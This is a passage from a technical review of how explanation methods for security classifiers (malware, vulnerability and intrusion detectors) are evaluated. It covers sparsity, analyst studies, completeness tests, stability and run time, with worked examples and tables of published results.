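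## Checking sparsity against what an analyst can use

Warnecke and colleagues argue that explanations should be sparse because a person can process only a limited number of features. Guo and colleagues also want explanations to name a small set. Neither group ran a user study, so the number of features that Warnecke and colleagues expect an expert to read, ten (fifty for DAMD), is a reasonable guess.

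An explanation can be too long for an analyst to use. Nobody will read the 2,048 instructions that LEMNA marked in one Android app. But a sparsity ranking also places an explanation with five features above one with ten, and there is much less evidence that analysts find the shorter one more useful.

### Studies with practitioners

Few studies of security explanations involve users at all, and those in the review by Nadeem and colleagues had a median of eight participants. A larger experiment comes from Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. An AI system recommended an answer, with one of four kinds of explanation:

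- a confidence bar
- a rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list
- a hybrid, which shows the confidence bar and reveals a rationale on request

Every participant saw four alerts with each kind.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
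|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The confidence bar, a single number, is the shortest possible explanation. Participants found that it took the least work, but they made their worst decisions with it. Out of 96 judgements for each kind of explanation, they got about 16 more right with the hybrid than with the bar. The difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual was not statistically significant.

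The experiment doesn't establish how many features to show, because it never varied the length of an explanation while keeping its type the same. It also had no condition without explanations. The recommendations came from a fixed rule template based on GPT, a language model, so the results may not apply to explanations of a security classifier. The trust figures are self-reported, and more trust is only better if the system is reliable. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, notes that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically.

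Interviews give a better idea of what analysts want to read. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and showed them example explanations, including highlighted features. Participants thought highlighted features would help them check whether a model was working correctly, but they wanted context, such as links to earlier events, to understand the security event and decide what to do next. Some also worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

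Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts, and interviewed 24 analysts. They too found that participants strongly preferred context to bare results. Participants were also willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Evaluating explanations by asking analysts whether they like them is therefore risky, because a convincing explanation can lead analysts to accept a wrong verdict.

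More context also means more work for analysts. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes a study, based on 32 interviews, which found that analysts now judge fewer cases but have to work through dense supporting information for each one, a burden the study calls "explanation load". Practitioners complain about both too much material and too little context, and a count of features measures only the first problem.

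### Explanations compared with analysts' own features

Another way to involve analysts is to ask them in advance which features matter. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* did this with the security team at Tallinn University of Technology. A recurrent network used roughly 40 features to classify groups of intrusion alerts as important or irrelevant. The team named five features that it uses to judge an alert's importance, including the alert's signature (the rule that triggered it) and how often that signature matches per day. The study doesn't report how many analysts chose these reference features, and nobody used the explanations to do a task.

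The study measured complexity as the entropy of the relevances. The table converts this entropy into an effective number of features, assuming the study used natural logarithms. It also shows how many of the analysts' five features were in each method's top five, averaged over 2,000 alerts.

| Method | Entropy | Effective number of features | Analysts' features in the top five | Relevance mass on analysts' features (mean ± standard deviation) |
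|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2.17 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 0.59 ± 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.26 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.78 ± 25.28 |
| SHAP | 2.47 | 11.8 | 2.4 | 0.65 ± 3.83 |
| LIME | 3.03 | 20.7 | 2.6 | 0.62 ± 9.70 |

Sparsity and agreement with analysts are different properties. IG gave the simplest explanations, but they included the fewest of the analysts' features. LIME's explanations were more than twice as long by this measure and included more of the analysts' features.

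The last column divides the relevance on the analysts' features by the sum of all relevances. Positive and negative values can nearly cancel in that sum, so the ratio can fall far outside the range 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 25. For example, if the analysts' features have a relevance of 0.50 and the rest add up to −0.49, the ratio is 50. With 2,000 alerts, the standard error of DeepLIFT's mean is about 0.57, so the mean of 0.78 is very imprecise. Using absolute values would keep the ratio between 0 and 1. The study's rank-based tests, which are less sensitive to extreme values, also favour DeepLIFT, as does the count of the analysts' features in the top five.

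Even that count measures agreement with the team, not faithfulness. The reference list is also the same for every alert, even though an alert may be important for an unusual reason.

### Few statements, but enough to see the cause

Research on vulnerable code uses "concise" in a sense closer to what an analyst needs. *Coca* (Cao, Lo and colleagues, 2024) defines a concise explanation as one that contains only a few crucial statements that are enough for an expert to understand the root cause. This definition covers both length, which the removal test for conciseness ignores, and whether the marked features are enough, which sparsity ignores.

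Their system explains detectors built on graph neural networks, which process code as a network of connected statements. They compare the set of statements in the explanation, $S_e$, with the set that the dataset marks as relevant to the bug, $S_p$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_e \cap S_p|}{|S_e|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S_e \cap S_p|}{|S_p|}$$

Precision falls when the explanation includes irrelevant lines, and recall falls when it leaves out relevant ones. One function in the encryption library OpenSSL contains a buffer overrun, and the dataset marks three of its statements as relevant. Coca returned five statements, including all three, so its precision was 60% and its recall 100% (the paper mistakenly labels the 60% figure as recall). Another method, mVulPreter, returned eight statements and found only one of the three.

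Cao and colleagues also tested how the goal of an explanation affects its length and coverage. They used 10,000 vulnerable functions, and the results below are for a detector called ReVeal.

| Explanation method | Looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Code that is enough to keep the verdict | 23% | 47% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Code whose removal changes the verdict | 39% | 35% |
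| Coca | Both | 50% | 58% |

Looking only for sufficient code brought in many irrelevant lines, while looking only for necessary code missed more of the bug. Coca's advantage comes partly from combining the two goals. These scores, too, measure agreement with a reference list rather than faithfulness.

Three master's students and two security experts then rated Coca's explanations for ten functions each. In 86% of cases they agreed at least somewhat that the explanation covered enough information, and in 94% that it was concise enough. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look because the participants also saw a description of each vulnerability and the statements marked in the dataset, so they already knew the answer. The explanations came from a different detector, DeepWuKong, for which Coca's average recall was only 48%. Either the dataset marks more statements than a reader needs,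 or the participants used the description to fill in what the explanations missed. Asking people to locate the bug without the description would distinguish the two.

### When a short list is still unreadable

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, showed short explanations to experts with more than ten years of experience. One expert looked at a sequence of ten log events, coloured by the relevance each of seven methods gave them. The expert knew the dataset and had only ten events to read, but still needed help to understand the colours. The expert also disagreed that the first event should rank highest and wanted to know how much confidence to place in each ranking.

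A second expert read the top ten features in PDF malware explanations from eight methods. The expert immediately chose the methods that ranked the average position of images first, including IG, and would have discarded the rest. But IG's top ten contained no count of JavaScript elements, which Bhusal and colleagues list among the key signs of malicious PDFs. Gradients, one of the methods the expert would have discarded, ranked two such counts second and fourth. An expert's approval may show that a list matches that person's beliefs, but it can't show which list describes the network. This expert also asked for a verbal explanation and for real examples in which a feature had helped.

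The individual features in an explanation are often hard to interpret. A byte or a placeholder such as `VAR0` means little out of context, and the semicolons and brackets that stand out in explanations for VulDeePecker mean even less. In contrast, Rastogi and colleagues' example explanations for a failed login highlight "invalid user", "admin" and the source address, which an analyst can understand immediately. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists explanation formats that don't correspond to operational security concepts among the most persistent barriers to using explanations.

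### Grouping features into familiar units

One remedy is to combine features into units that analysts already use, such as a line of code, a function, a network connection or a behaviour like "sends text messages". This can shorten an explanation considerably. IG's ten PDF features include three about the positions of images, two about those of end-of-file markers and two about time zones. Merging each group into one unit leaves six units in total.

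For methods such as IG, whose relevances add up to a change in the score, a group's relevance is the sum of its members' relevances. Suppose a snippet has 50 tokens in ten lines of five, and an explanation gives five tokens a relevance of 1 and the rest 0. The area under the MAZ curve, calculated by token, is 0.9 wherever those five tokens are. Calculated by line, it is also 0.9 if they are all on one line, but falls to 0.5 if they are on five different lines. The analyst then has to read five lines instead of one.

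Sums can mislead in two ways. A long line with twelve tokens of 0.05 each gets 0.6 and outranks a line whose only relevant token has 0.5. If a line contains tokens of 0.6 and −0.6, the sum is zero, although both tokens strongly influenced the network's output in opposite directions. Showing the positive and negative sums separately, along with the largest single value, avoids both problems. The grouping should follow the structure of the data and be the same for all methods, since otherwise a developer could choose groups that make one method look sparse. The removal test should also remove whole groups.

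Larger units bring the explanation closer to an analyst's work. In *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM* (2024), six malware analysts worked with a language model's description of each function in a program. *TraceRAG* (2025) uses a language model to write reports on an Android app's behaviour. Specialists from Google's Android security team reviewed 31 of these reports and flagged wrong behaviour categories six times. Such errors come from the translation into behaviours, so a faithful relevance vector doesn't guarantee a correct description. An analyst should be able to open each description and see the features behind it.

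### Leaving out what the analyst needs

A short explanation can also omit the evidence an analyst needs to act. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) added explanations to an intrusion detector that works on a graph of system events, in which an edge records, for example, that one program started another. In the test attack, a web server started a command shell, which wrote a library file and then connected to an outside address. The explanation ranked these three edges in that order. Removing any one of them lowered the anomaly score by 41% to 78% and stopped the alert.

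One of the explanation methods in PROVEX sometimes gave moderate scores to many edges. Dhanuka and Rastogi suggest showing only the top two when this happens, to avoid overwhelming the analyst. In the test attack, a limit of two would hide the connection to the outside address, which an analyst would need to block that address and look for other infected machines. They also suspect that analysts would prefer descriptions such as "process X opened a socket to Y" to raw node numbers. They ran no formal user study and state that their usability claims rest on intuition and limited feedback.

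An analyst's decision may also depend on a machine's history, who uses it and whether the same address appeared in last week's incident. If the classifier does not receive this information as input, listing more features from the relevance vector will not supply it. The hybrid in Rajhans's experiment suggests a workable compromise, with a short first view and more detail on request. The detailed view can include both the lower-ranked features and this context, as long as it separates them, because only the features explain the verdict.

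### Setting and testing a feature budget

The right length for an explanation depends on the job. An analyst who triages alerts has seconds for each one, while a malware researcher may have a day. The following procedure sets a feature budget, the maximum number of units in the first view, for a given job.

1. **Define the decision and the time for it.** Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts per day for a security operations centre, or one every 23 seconds. Four analysts on duty at all times would have about 90 seconds per alert, and perhaps 20 of those could go to the explanation.
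2. **Choose the units.** Ask a few analysts what they write in their own case notes, and group the features accordingly.
3. **Measure the reading time.** Have analysts say what each unit tells them about the alert, and time them. If a unit takes 4 seconds, the budget is 20 / 4 = 5 units. Drop or rename any unit that they can't interpret.
4. **Check what fits.** Keep only the top five units of each input and see whether the network's verdict survives, using a replacement value that suits the data. If it survives for only 60% of the alerts, the display should mark the other 40% as verdicts that rest on more evidence than it shows.
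5. **Test several lengths with users.** Compare no explanation, the budget and twice the budget, and include random explanations of the same length as a control. Each person should see all the conditions in varying order, with different alerts in each.
6. **Include wrong verdicts.** If the classifier is right on 90% of the test alerts, a participant who always agrees with it scores 90% without reading anything. Half of the alerts could have a wrong verdict, and the results should show separately how often people accept wrong verdicts and reject correct ones.
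7. **Record decisions, time and workload.** Trust ratings can supplement these but can't replace them.

The test needs more judgements than most studies collect. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct with the usual error rates takes about 290 independent judgements per condition, or 12 each from 24 people. Repeated answers from one person are not fully independent, so the exact number depends on the design. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned triage study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but leaves the experiment to future work. Including both groups makes recruitment easier, but their results should be analysed separately, given how novices responded to written rationales in Rajhans's experiment.

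Participants also need practice before the measurements begin. Nadeem and colleagues report that analysts can need a full day to get used to even a simple tool that lists the top anomalies. Without practice, the test would measure how unfamiliar the display is. The budget should be the shortest explanation length beyond which decisions stop improving, provided explanations of that length don't lead analysts to dismiss more real attacks.

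## Testing whether every input gets an explanation

A feature budget doesn't help when a verdict has no explanation. In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues called an explanation method complete if it could create results for all the data a user might be interested in. In 2020, they adopted a stricter definition that requires a non-degenerate explanation for every possible input of the network. An operator can check the 2019 property on their own files, but the 2020 property also covers unseen inputs, including those an attacker designs. One counterexample is enough to refute the 2020 property, which no finite test can prove.

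Warnecke's thesis defines an explanation as degenerate if its relevance vector consists of zeros, undefined numbers, or one constant value for all features. Noise should count too, though a program that only looks for zeros and constants would miss it. The 2019 paper shows an image of the digit 1 for which LEMNA returned a random pattern, because erasing parts of the 1 never turned it into another digit.

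The attribution axiom also called completeness requires relevances to sum to the change in output, but it does not test whether every input gets a useful explanation. An all-zero vector satisfies it whenever the baseline and the input produce the same output, so a method can satisfy the axiom and still return nothing useful. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* and *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) both require a *correct* explanation of every traffic sample, which is far harder to establish because a plausible but wrong explanation also counts as a failure. Comprehensiveness, a term from research on text classifiers, is the drop in the score after removing the marked words, which is the same as the removal test for conciseness.

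### How random perturbations fail

LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA all fit a regression to the network's outputs on perturbations of the input. If every perturbation gets the same output, the best fit is a constant function, so its coefficients, and therefore the relevances, are all zero.

Suppose we test the toy detector from the removal test by making 500 perturbed copies of an app, keeping each of its features with probability one half. The malicious app has all six features and becomes benign exactly when both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are missing, which happens in about a quarter of the copies, or 125. A benign app with only $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ has eight possible perturbed versions, and the detector labels all eight benign. None of its 500 copies changes label, and making more copies wouldn't produce a change.

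Warnecke and colleagues found an app in Drebin+ whose benign verdict Gradients explained but SHAP did not. Gradients attributed the verdict to the app's touchscreen feature, launcher entry and internet permission. SHAP gave zero relevance to these three and to every other feature shown, including a web-browser component and two web addresses. (The 2020 caption attributes the app to a malware family, FakeInstaller, but the paper's text and the caption in Warnecke's thesis call it benign.) They attribute the empty explanation to an imbalance in the features. Only a few features make an app malicious, so randomly removing features from a malicious app often produces a benign copy, while removing features from a benign app rarely produces a malicious one.

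The thesis adds that the regression becomes ill-posed, but this conflates two problems that need different checks. When all the outputs are identical, the regression has a clear answer, which is zero for every coefficient. It becomes ill-posed when there are more features than perturbations. For an app with 520,000 instructions and 500 perturbations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and the solver's settings determine which one the analyst sees, so the explanation is noise.

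### Counting label flips

Warnecke and colleagues measured completeness by counting how many perturbations of each input changed the label, not by inspecting the explanations. In 2019 they found that black-box methods gave meaningful results if at least 20 of 500 perturbations, or 4%, came from the opposite class. In 2020 they used 5% and said only that this can be enough in some cases. An input below the threshold counts as incomplete.

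| System | Benign or safe inputs with enough flips, 2019 / 2020 | Malicious or vulnerable inputs with enough flips, 2019 / 2020 | Incomplete overall, 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 32.6% / 24.2% | 99.1% / 97.1% | 58.6% / 66.3% |
| Mimicus+ | 87.8% / 73.5% | 99.5% / 98.9% | 6.1% / 14.2% |
| DAMD | 2.8% / 5.9% | 97.2% / 94.8% | 44.7% / 44.9% |
| VulDeePecker | 95.0% / 90.5% | 95.8% / 99.8% | 7.5% / 7.1% |
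| Mean | 54.6% / 48.3% | 97.9% / 97.7% | 29.2% / 33.15% |

The tables are a better source for these figures than the text. The text of the 2020 appendix still gives the 2019 values (29% overall, 32.6% for Drebin+ and 2.8% for DAMD), all of which differ from the table beside it. The main text of the same paper gives a third value for benign Drebin+ apps, 31%. Warnecke's thesis corrects the appendix figures but keeps the 31%.

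The 2019 row for VulDeePecker lists the overall share of inputs that fall short as 7.5%, but it can't be higher than 5.0%, because the shares for the two classes are 5.0% and 4.2%. Benign DAMD apps do better under the stricter threshold than under the looser one, which would be impossible with the same apps and perturbations. The two versions must therefore come from different runs, so the rise from 29.2% to 33.15% doesn't measure the effect of the threshold alone.

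Nearly all the failures are benign inputs, so the overall share of failures depends on the mix of classes. The Drebin+ totals imply that about 87% of the apps were benign. With 99% benign apps, a more realistic mix for an app store, the incomplete share would be 75% based on the 2020 figures. For an analyst who only wants to know why the detector raised an alert, the relevant figure is closer to the 3% of malicious apps that lack a complete explanation. The failures matter most to someone investigating malware that the detector missed, because the detector classified those files as benign.

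### Flips are a stand-in for bad explanations

The flip count assumes that a regression can learn only from changed labels, which holds only if the network returns just a label, as some online services do. If the network returns a score, a regression can also learn from changes in that score. In the benign toy app, the malicious score is 0.076 with $x_4$ and 0.100 without it, regardless of $x_5$ and $x_6$. An ordinary regression on the scores recovers this exactly, giving $x_4$ a relevance of 0.024 for the benign verdict and the other two features zero. This explanation is correct even though the input has no flips.

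Regularisation can remove such small effects. Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. Suppose the penalty moves each coefficient up to 0.04 towards zero. In the malicious toy app, the coefficient of $x_1$ falls from 0.27 to 0.23, so the explanation still has a non-zero coefficient. In the benign app, the coefficient of 0.024 becomes zero, which leaves the whole vector at zero and the explanation empty. The penalty setting causes this, and a weaker penalty would fix it.

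An all-zero vector can be correct. Shapley values add up to the difference between the input's score and the score of an empty input. If a network assigns a 99.99% probability of being benign to both an app and an empty input, there is almost no difference to distribute among the app's features, so values near zero can be accurate.

This can't explain most of the Drebin+ failures, though. Removing the features that Integrated Gradients (IG) ranked highest cut the average score of the original class to 0.446 over 40 removals. If 87% of those apps were benign too, their average benign score can't have been above 0.51, so removing the right features does change many benign verdicts. Random removal seldom removes those features together. If each feature is kept with probability one half, a verdict that changes only when ten particular features are all missing will change in an average of one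 in 1,024 copies.

An input can also pass the flip count and still get a worthless explanation, because the regression can return mostly noise even when many perturbations change the label. On DAMD, 94.8% of the malicious apps had enough flips in 2020. Yet when Warnecke and colleagues ran each black-box method several times on the same apps, the top 50 instructions overlapped between runs by an average of 4.0% for LIME, 1.6% for LEMNA and 0.7% for SHAP. These averages include benign apps, but even if those had no overlap, LIME's average for the malicious apps would be only about 7%.

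Some methods depend on labels by design. Quantitative Input Influence, which Warnecke and colleagues left out of their comparison, gives a yes/no feature a relevance of 1 if changing it alone changes the class, and 0 otherwise. No single change does that in the malicious toy app, because the app stays malicious without $x_1$ if $x_2$ remains, without $x_2$ if $x_1$ remains, and without $x_3$. The relevance vector is therefore all zeros for an input with about 125 flips.

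It is better to test the explanations directly:

1. Run the method on each input with a fixed time limit, and record crashes, time-outs and undefined numbers.
2. Before any scaling, flag vectors that are constant or whose largest absolute relevance is negligible, say below 0.001 on a score from 0 to 1. (Left in, all-zero vectors can also pass as perfectly sparse.)
3. Run randomised methods again with a different random seed. If the top features overlap no more than two random lists would, flag the explanation as noise.
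4. For each flagged input, search for features whose removal changes the score. If there are some, the method failed. If even removing everything gradually leaves the score where it was, zeros are a fair answer.
5. Report the failures separately for each verdict and each kind of failure.

The flip count is still a useful warning because it shows which inputs most need these checks. It requires no extra classification, since the method has to classify the perturbations anyway.

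### White-box methods and vanishing gradients

Warnecke and colleagues did not run the completeness test on white-box methods, arguing that these methods always produce a result because they compute relevances from the weights in a fixed series of steps. The 2020 paper says that several white-box methods are "complete by definition", the thesis says most are, and both mark Gradients, IG and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as complete. A fixed series of steps guarantees an output, but the 2020 definition of completeness requires more than that.

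A network with one hidden neuron is enough for a counterexample. Let $x_1$ be access to the contacts and $x_2$ access to the internet, and let

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5), \qquad z = -2 + 8h$$

where $z$ is again the malicious score before the softmax. An app with both permissions has $h = 0.5$ and $z = 2$, for a malicious score of 0.881. An app that has only access to the contacts has $h = 0$ and $z = -2$, so the network calls it benign with a score of 0.881.

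For the benign app, all three white-box methods return zeros. A small change to either feature leaves $h$ at zero, so both gradients are zero. The gradients are also zero at every point on the path from an empty app to this one, so their sum along that path, which IG uses, is zero too. LRP assigns the features no relevance because the hidden neuron contributed nothing to the output. IG's relevances add up to the difference in output between the app and the empty baseline, which is zero, so IG satisfies its axiom but fails the 2020 definition on the same input.

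Gradients can also vanish because of rounding. In a two-class network, the slope of the softmax score $s$ with respect to $z$ is $s(1-s)$. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a score with $z = 20$ rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0 and every feature gets a relevance of zero. Explaining $z$ instead of $s$ avoids this. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* reports that the iNNvestigate toolbox, which Warnecke and colleagues used for most of their white-box explanations, does not work with a softmax layer, so its users have to explain $z$ anyway.

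The neurons in a network with hundreds of them are unlikely to all be inactive at once, and white-box methods probably return an informative explanation for almost every ordinary file. Testing this requires counting the files that get one.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose a method fails on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ randomly drawn inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

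$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 inputs and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 inputs without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. Even with no failures on all 129,013 Drebin apps, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 43,000. A single failure among 100 inputs raises the bound to about 4.7% and shows that the method is not complete in the strict sense.

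The bound holds for inputs drawn at random from the same source as future ones. Each class needs its own bound, because failures in a rare class barely show in a mixed sample.

### The 2025 experiment on network attacks

*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* measured completeness for DeepLift, IG and LRP on three intrusion datasets, using 100 samples from each class. The test changes the value of a sample's top-ranked feature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the predicted class changes, the explanation is valid. Otherwise, the feature stays at a changed value and the test moves on to the second-ranked feature. Completeness is the share of samples whose class changes.

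| Dataset | Class | DeepLift | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | Normal | 0% | 90% | 96% |
| | Denial of service | 24% | 84% | 99% |
| | Port scan | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| CICIDS-2017 | Normal | 87% | 40% | 81% |
| | Denial of service | 43% | 83% | 97% |
| | Port scan | 98% | 31% | 0% |
| | Botnet | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| | Brute force | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| | Infiltration | 98% | 3% | 0% |
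| | Web attack | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| NSL-KDD | Normal | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| | Denial of service | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| | Probe | 12% | 16% | 24% |
| | User gains administrator rights | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| | Break-in from outside | 30% | 34% | 33% |

Only three of the 45 results are 100%, and the sampling bound allows a failure rate of up to 3% for each of them. On a network with a million port scans a day, that could leave 30,000 scans without a valid explanation. LRP's result for port scans drops from 100% on one dataset to 0% on another, so a perfect score on one network doesn't reliably predict the score on another.

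These percentages, though, measure whether changing two features can change the class, not completeness in the 2020 sense. The result depends as much on the network as on the explanation. For the malicious toy app, the Shapley explanation used in the removal test ranks $x_3$ first and $x_1$ second. Changing both leaves the app malicious because $x_2$ is still there, so a correct explanation fails the two-feature test. An all-zero explanation has no ranking, but a program that breaks ties by position would change $x_1$ and $x_2$. That makes the app benign, so the empty explanation passes.

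The study plausibly gives the limit of two features as one reason for the low scores. It set the limit because calling IG and LRP repeatedly used so much memory that the program often crashed. It still describes white-box methods as complete by default, based on the 2020 paper, and suggests that an invalid explanation probably points to a fault in the model. If invalid explanations are attributed to the model, no result could count against the claim of completeness. A control that changes two randomly chosen features would have been more informative, because only the class changes that random choices don't produce can be credited to the explanation method. The crashes are also relevant evidence, because an analyst whose tool runs out of memory gets no explanation for the alert, even if the method is complete in theory.

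### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Tests on random samples are weak evidence of how well explanations work against an attacker who looks for failures. One way to cause such failures is to add redundancy. Suppose the toy detector recognises ten interchangeable ways of sending a text message instead of two, and a malware author builds in all ten. A perturbation removes the evidence only if it turns off all ten, which happens about once in 1,024 copies, so 500 perturbations produce about 0.5 flips on average. Even with five ways, the expected number is only 16, below both published thresholds. A regression on the scores still gives $x_3$ a coefficient of about 0.28, but it gives each way of sending messages only about 0.001. The explanation therefore leaves out the main reason the detector caught the malware. Exact Shapley values work better here because they split the 3 points evenly, 0.3 for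 each way, and adding these up as a group restores the full amount.

Large inputs can also go unexplained because the method takes too long. In 2019, LEMNA needed 686 seconds for an average DAMD app and about an hour for the largest. If a security team allows five minutes per file, LEMNA can't explain the average app in time, and an attacker can slow it down further by padding a program with code that does nothing. Evaluators should therefore report the time limit and hardware with any completeness figure, and count time-outs as failures.

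The smallest app in the DAMD data is eight bytes long and benign. Warnecke and colleagues report that no combination of zeroed features makes the classifier label it malicious. There are only 256 combinations, so an evaluator can confirm this by trying them all.

*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* tests explanations on hostile inputs made with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the network's decision boundary. The tests use three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. Under attack, SHAP scored higher than LIME on completeness, while LIME's list of top features changed less. However, DeepFool is designed to change the classification, so a tougher test of completeness would search directly for inputs that keep their classification but make the explanation empty, noisy or slow to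 produce.

### Filling the gaps

The easiest remedy is to change the share of features that the perturbations keep. In the malicious toy app, keeping each feature with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 cuts the expected flips from 125 to 5, and keeping it with probability 0.2 raises them to 320. A method that removes few features in some copies and nearly all in others is more likely to find a verdict that rests on many features together.

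No such setting works for the benign toy app, because the verdict depends on features the app lacks, so perturbations must also switch features on. If each of the six features is on or off at random, three quarters of the copies contain $x_1$ or $x_2$ and become malicious. In the regression, the absence of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ then supports the benign verdict. With thousands of features, switching on half of them would produce apps unlike any real one, so it makes sense to add only a few at a time.

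Reference samples do this more realistically, by comparing the input with a real sample of the other class instead of an empty one and swapping features between the two. In the one-neuron network, IG returned only zeros for the app with access to the contacts. When the baseline is an app with both permissions, IG gives $x_2$ a relevance of 4 for the benign verdict and $x_1$ a relevance of zero. This means the app is benign because it lacks internet access, which matches how the network works. The explanation depends on the reference sample, so an analyst should use several similar malicious samples and check that the same absences recur.

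If an analyst can only query a network, Warnecke and colleagues suggest training a surrogate, a second network that imitates the first, and explaining it with a white-box method. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, they trained surrogates with one, two or three hidden layers on the original networks' predictions; the originals had two hidden layers. LRP's top ten features for a surrogate overlapped with those for the original by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. They conclude that this approach works better than black-box methods, although it assumes an unlimited number of queries.

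A surrogate's weights are always available, but an explanation computed from them describes the surrogate rather than the original network. On Mimicus+, four or five of the surrogate's top ten features were not in the original's top ten. Agreement between several surrogates doesn't show that they match the original, since on Drebin+ their explanations overlapped more with one another (about 85%) than with the original's. A better check is to remove the surrogate's top features from the input and query the remote original to see whether they affect its output, which takes only a few queries per file.

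Warnecke and colleagues recommend perturbation-based methods in security only where something else can make up for the missing explanations. A triage tool, for example, could run a second method when the first one fails and label each result with the method that produced it. If both fail, the tool should show "no explanation found" together with the score of an empty input. If it instead sorted a vector of zeros and displayed the first ten features, the list would look like a real explanation to the analyst.

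## Reading the three measures together and comparing studies

An explanation can do well on any one of the three measures and still be no use to an analyst. The removal test depends only on the order of the features. If we take the Integrated Gradients (IG) explanations of PDF files in Mimicus+, keep the order, and replace the relevances with evenly spaced values from 1 down to 1/135, the area under the removal curve stays at 0.206, the best of the six methods. But 108 of the 135 features now have a relevance above 0.2, and the sparsity area falls from 0.858 to about 0.50. A milder case occurs in real data, where LIME has the lowest removal area of the six methods on VulDeePecker but the second-lowest sparsity.

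Gradients has the opposite problem on DAMD. It gives a short list of instructions, but most of them are the wrong ones. Its sparsity area is 0.949, but its removal area is 0.858, compared with 0.499 for IG.

A method can also return something for every input without using the network at all. In 2020, Fan and colleagues used stability as one of three metrics in their sanity checks on explanations of Android malware. A program that printed the same ten features for every app, starting with the permission to send text messages, would be perfectly stable, fast and very sparse. It would also pass a completeness check that only detects zeros and constants. Only the removal test could reveal the problem, and perhaps not clearly, because many malicious apps do send text messages. Comparing the explanations of different apps is a simple extra check. If two unrelated apps share as many top features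 as two runs on the same app, the stability score is uninformative.

### Stability, efficiency and robustness

Warnecke and colleagues measure stability by explaining the same input several times and comparing the top features. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of the $k$ most relevant features in two runs, their overlap is

$$IS(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Two top-ten lists with four features in common have an overlap of 0.4. The scores in the 2020 experiments are average overlaps over three runs, with $k = 10$ for three of the systems and $k = 50$ for DAMD. Gradients, IG and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) score 1 because they repeat the same calculation every time. The highest score for a black-box method on any system was LIME's 0.480 on Drebin+, so on average more than half of its top ten features changed between runs.

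Two random lists of $k$ features, drawn from $d$ features in total, overlap by $k/d$ on average. That is 0.20 for ten of the 50 tokens in VulDeePecker and 0.07 for ten of the 135 PDF features. LIME scored 0.446 on both systems, which is a much better result on the PDF files because the overlap expected by chance is lower. The random seed has to change between runs, since any sampling method gives identical results when the seed stays the same.

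For efficiency, Warnecke and colleagues ask only that a method doesn't delay an expert's usual work, and they set no time limit. Run times depend heavily on the experimental setup. In 2020, IG took 0.00005 seconds per PDF file when the program explained many files at once. Shreekumar and colleagues explained about 2,000 PDF files one at a time on a laptop, and IG took 10.86 seconds in total, or about 100 times as long per file. The 2020 times for black-box methods also exclude the time spent creating the perturbations and running the network on them. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* points out that evaluations can report efficiency without comparing it to prediction time, although an operator could use that ratio to estimate how much extra computing power explanations will need.

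Robustness is the least developed of the three, and Warnecke and colleagues ran no experiment on it. They rated all six methods weak based on published attacks, mostly on images, that manipulate explanations independently of predictions. They add that such attacks are harder on security data, because yes/no features can't be changed slightly and changing code may break the program.

### The 2020 rating

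Warnecke and colleagues combined their results by averaging each measure over the four systems.

| Method | Removal area (lower is better) | Sparsity area (higher is better) | Marked complete | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.431 | 0.886 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.05 |
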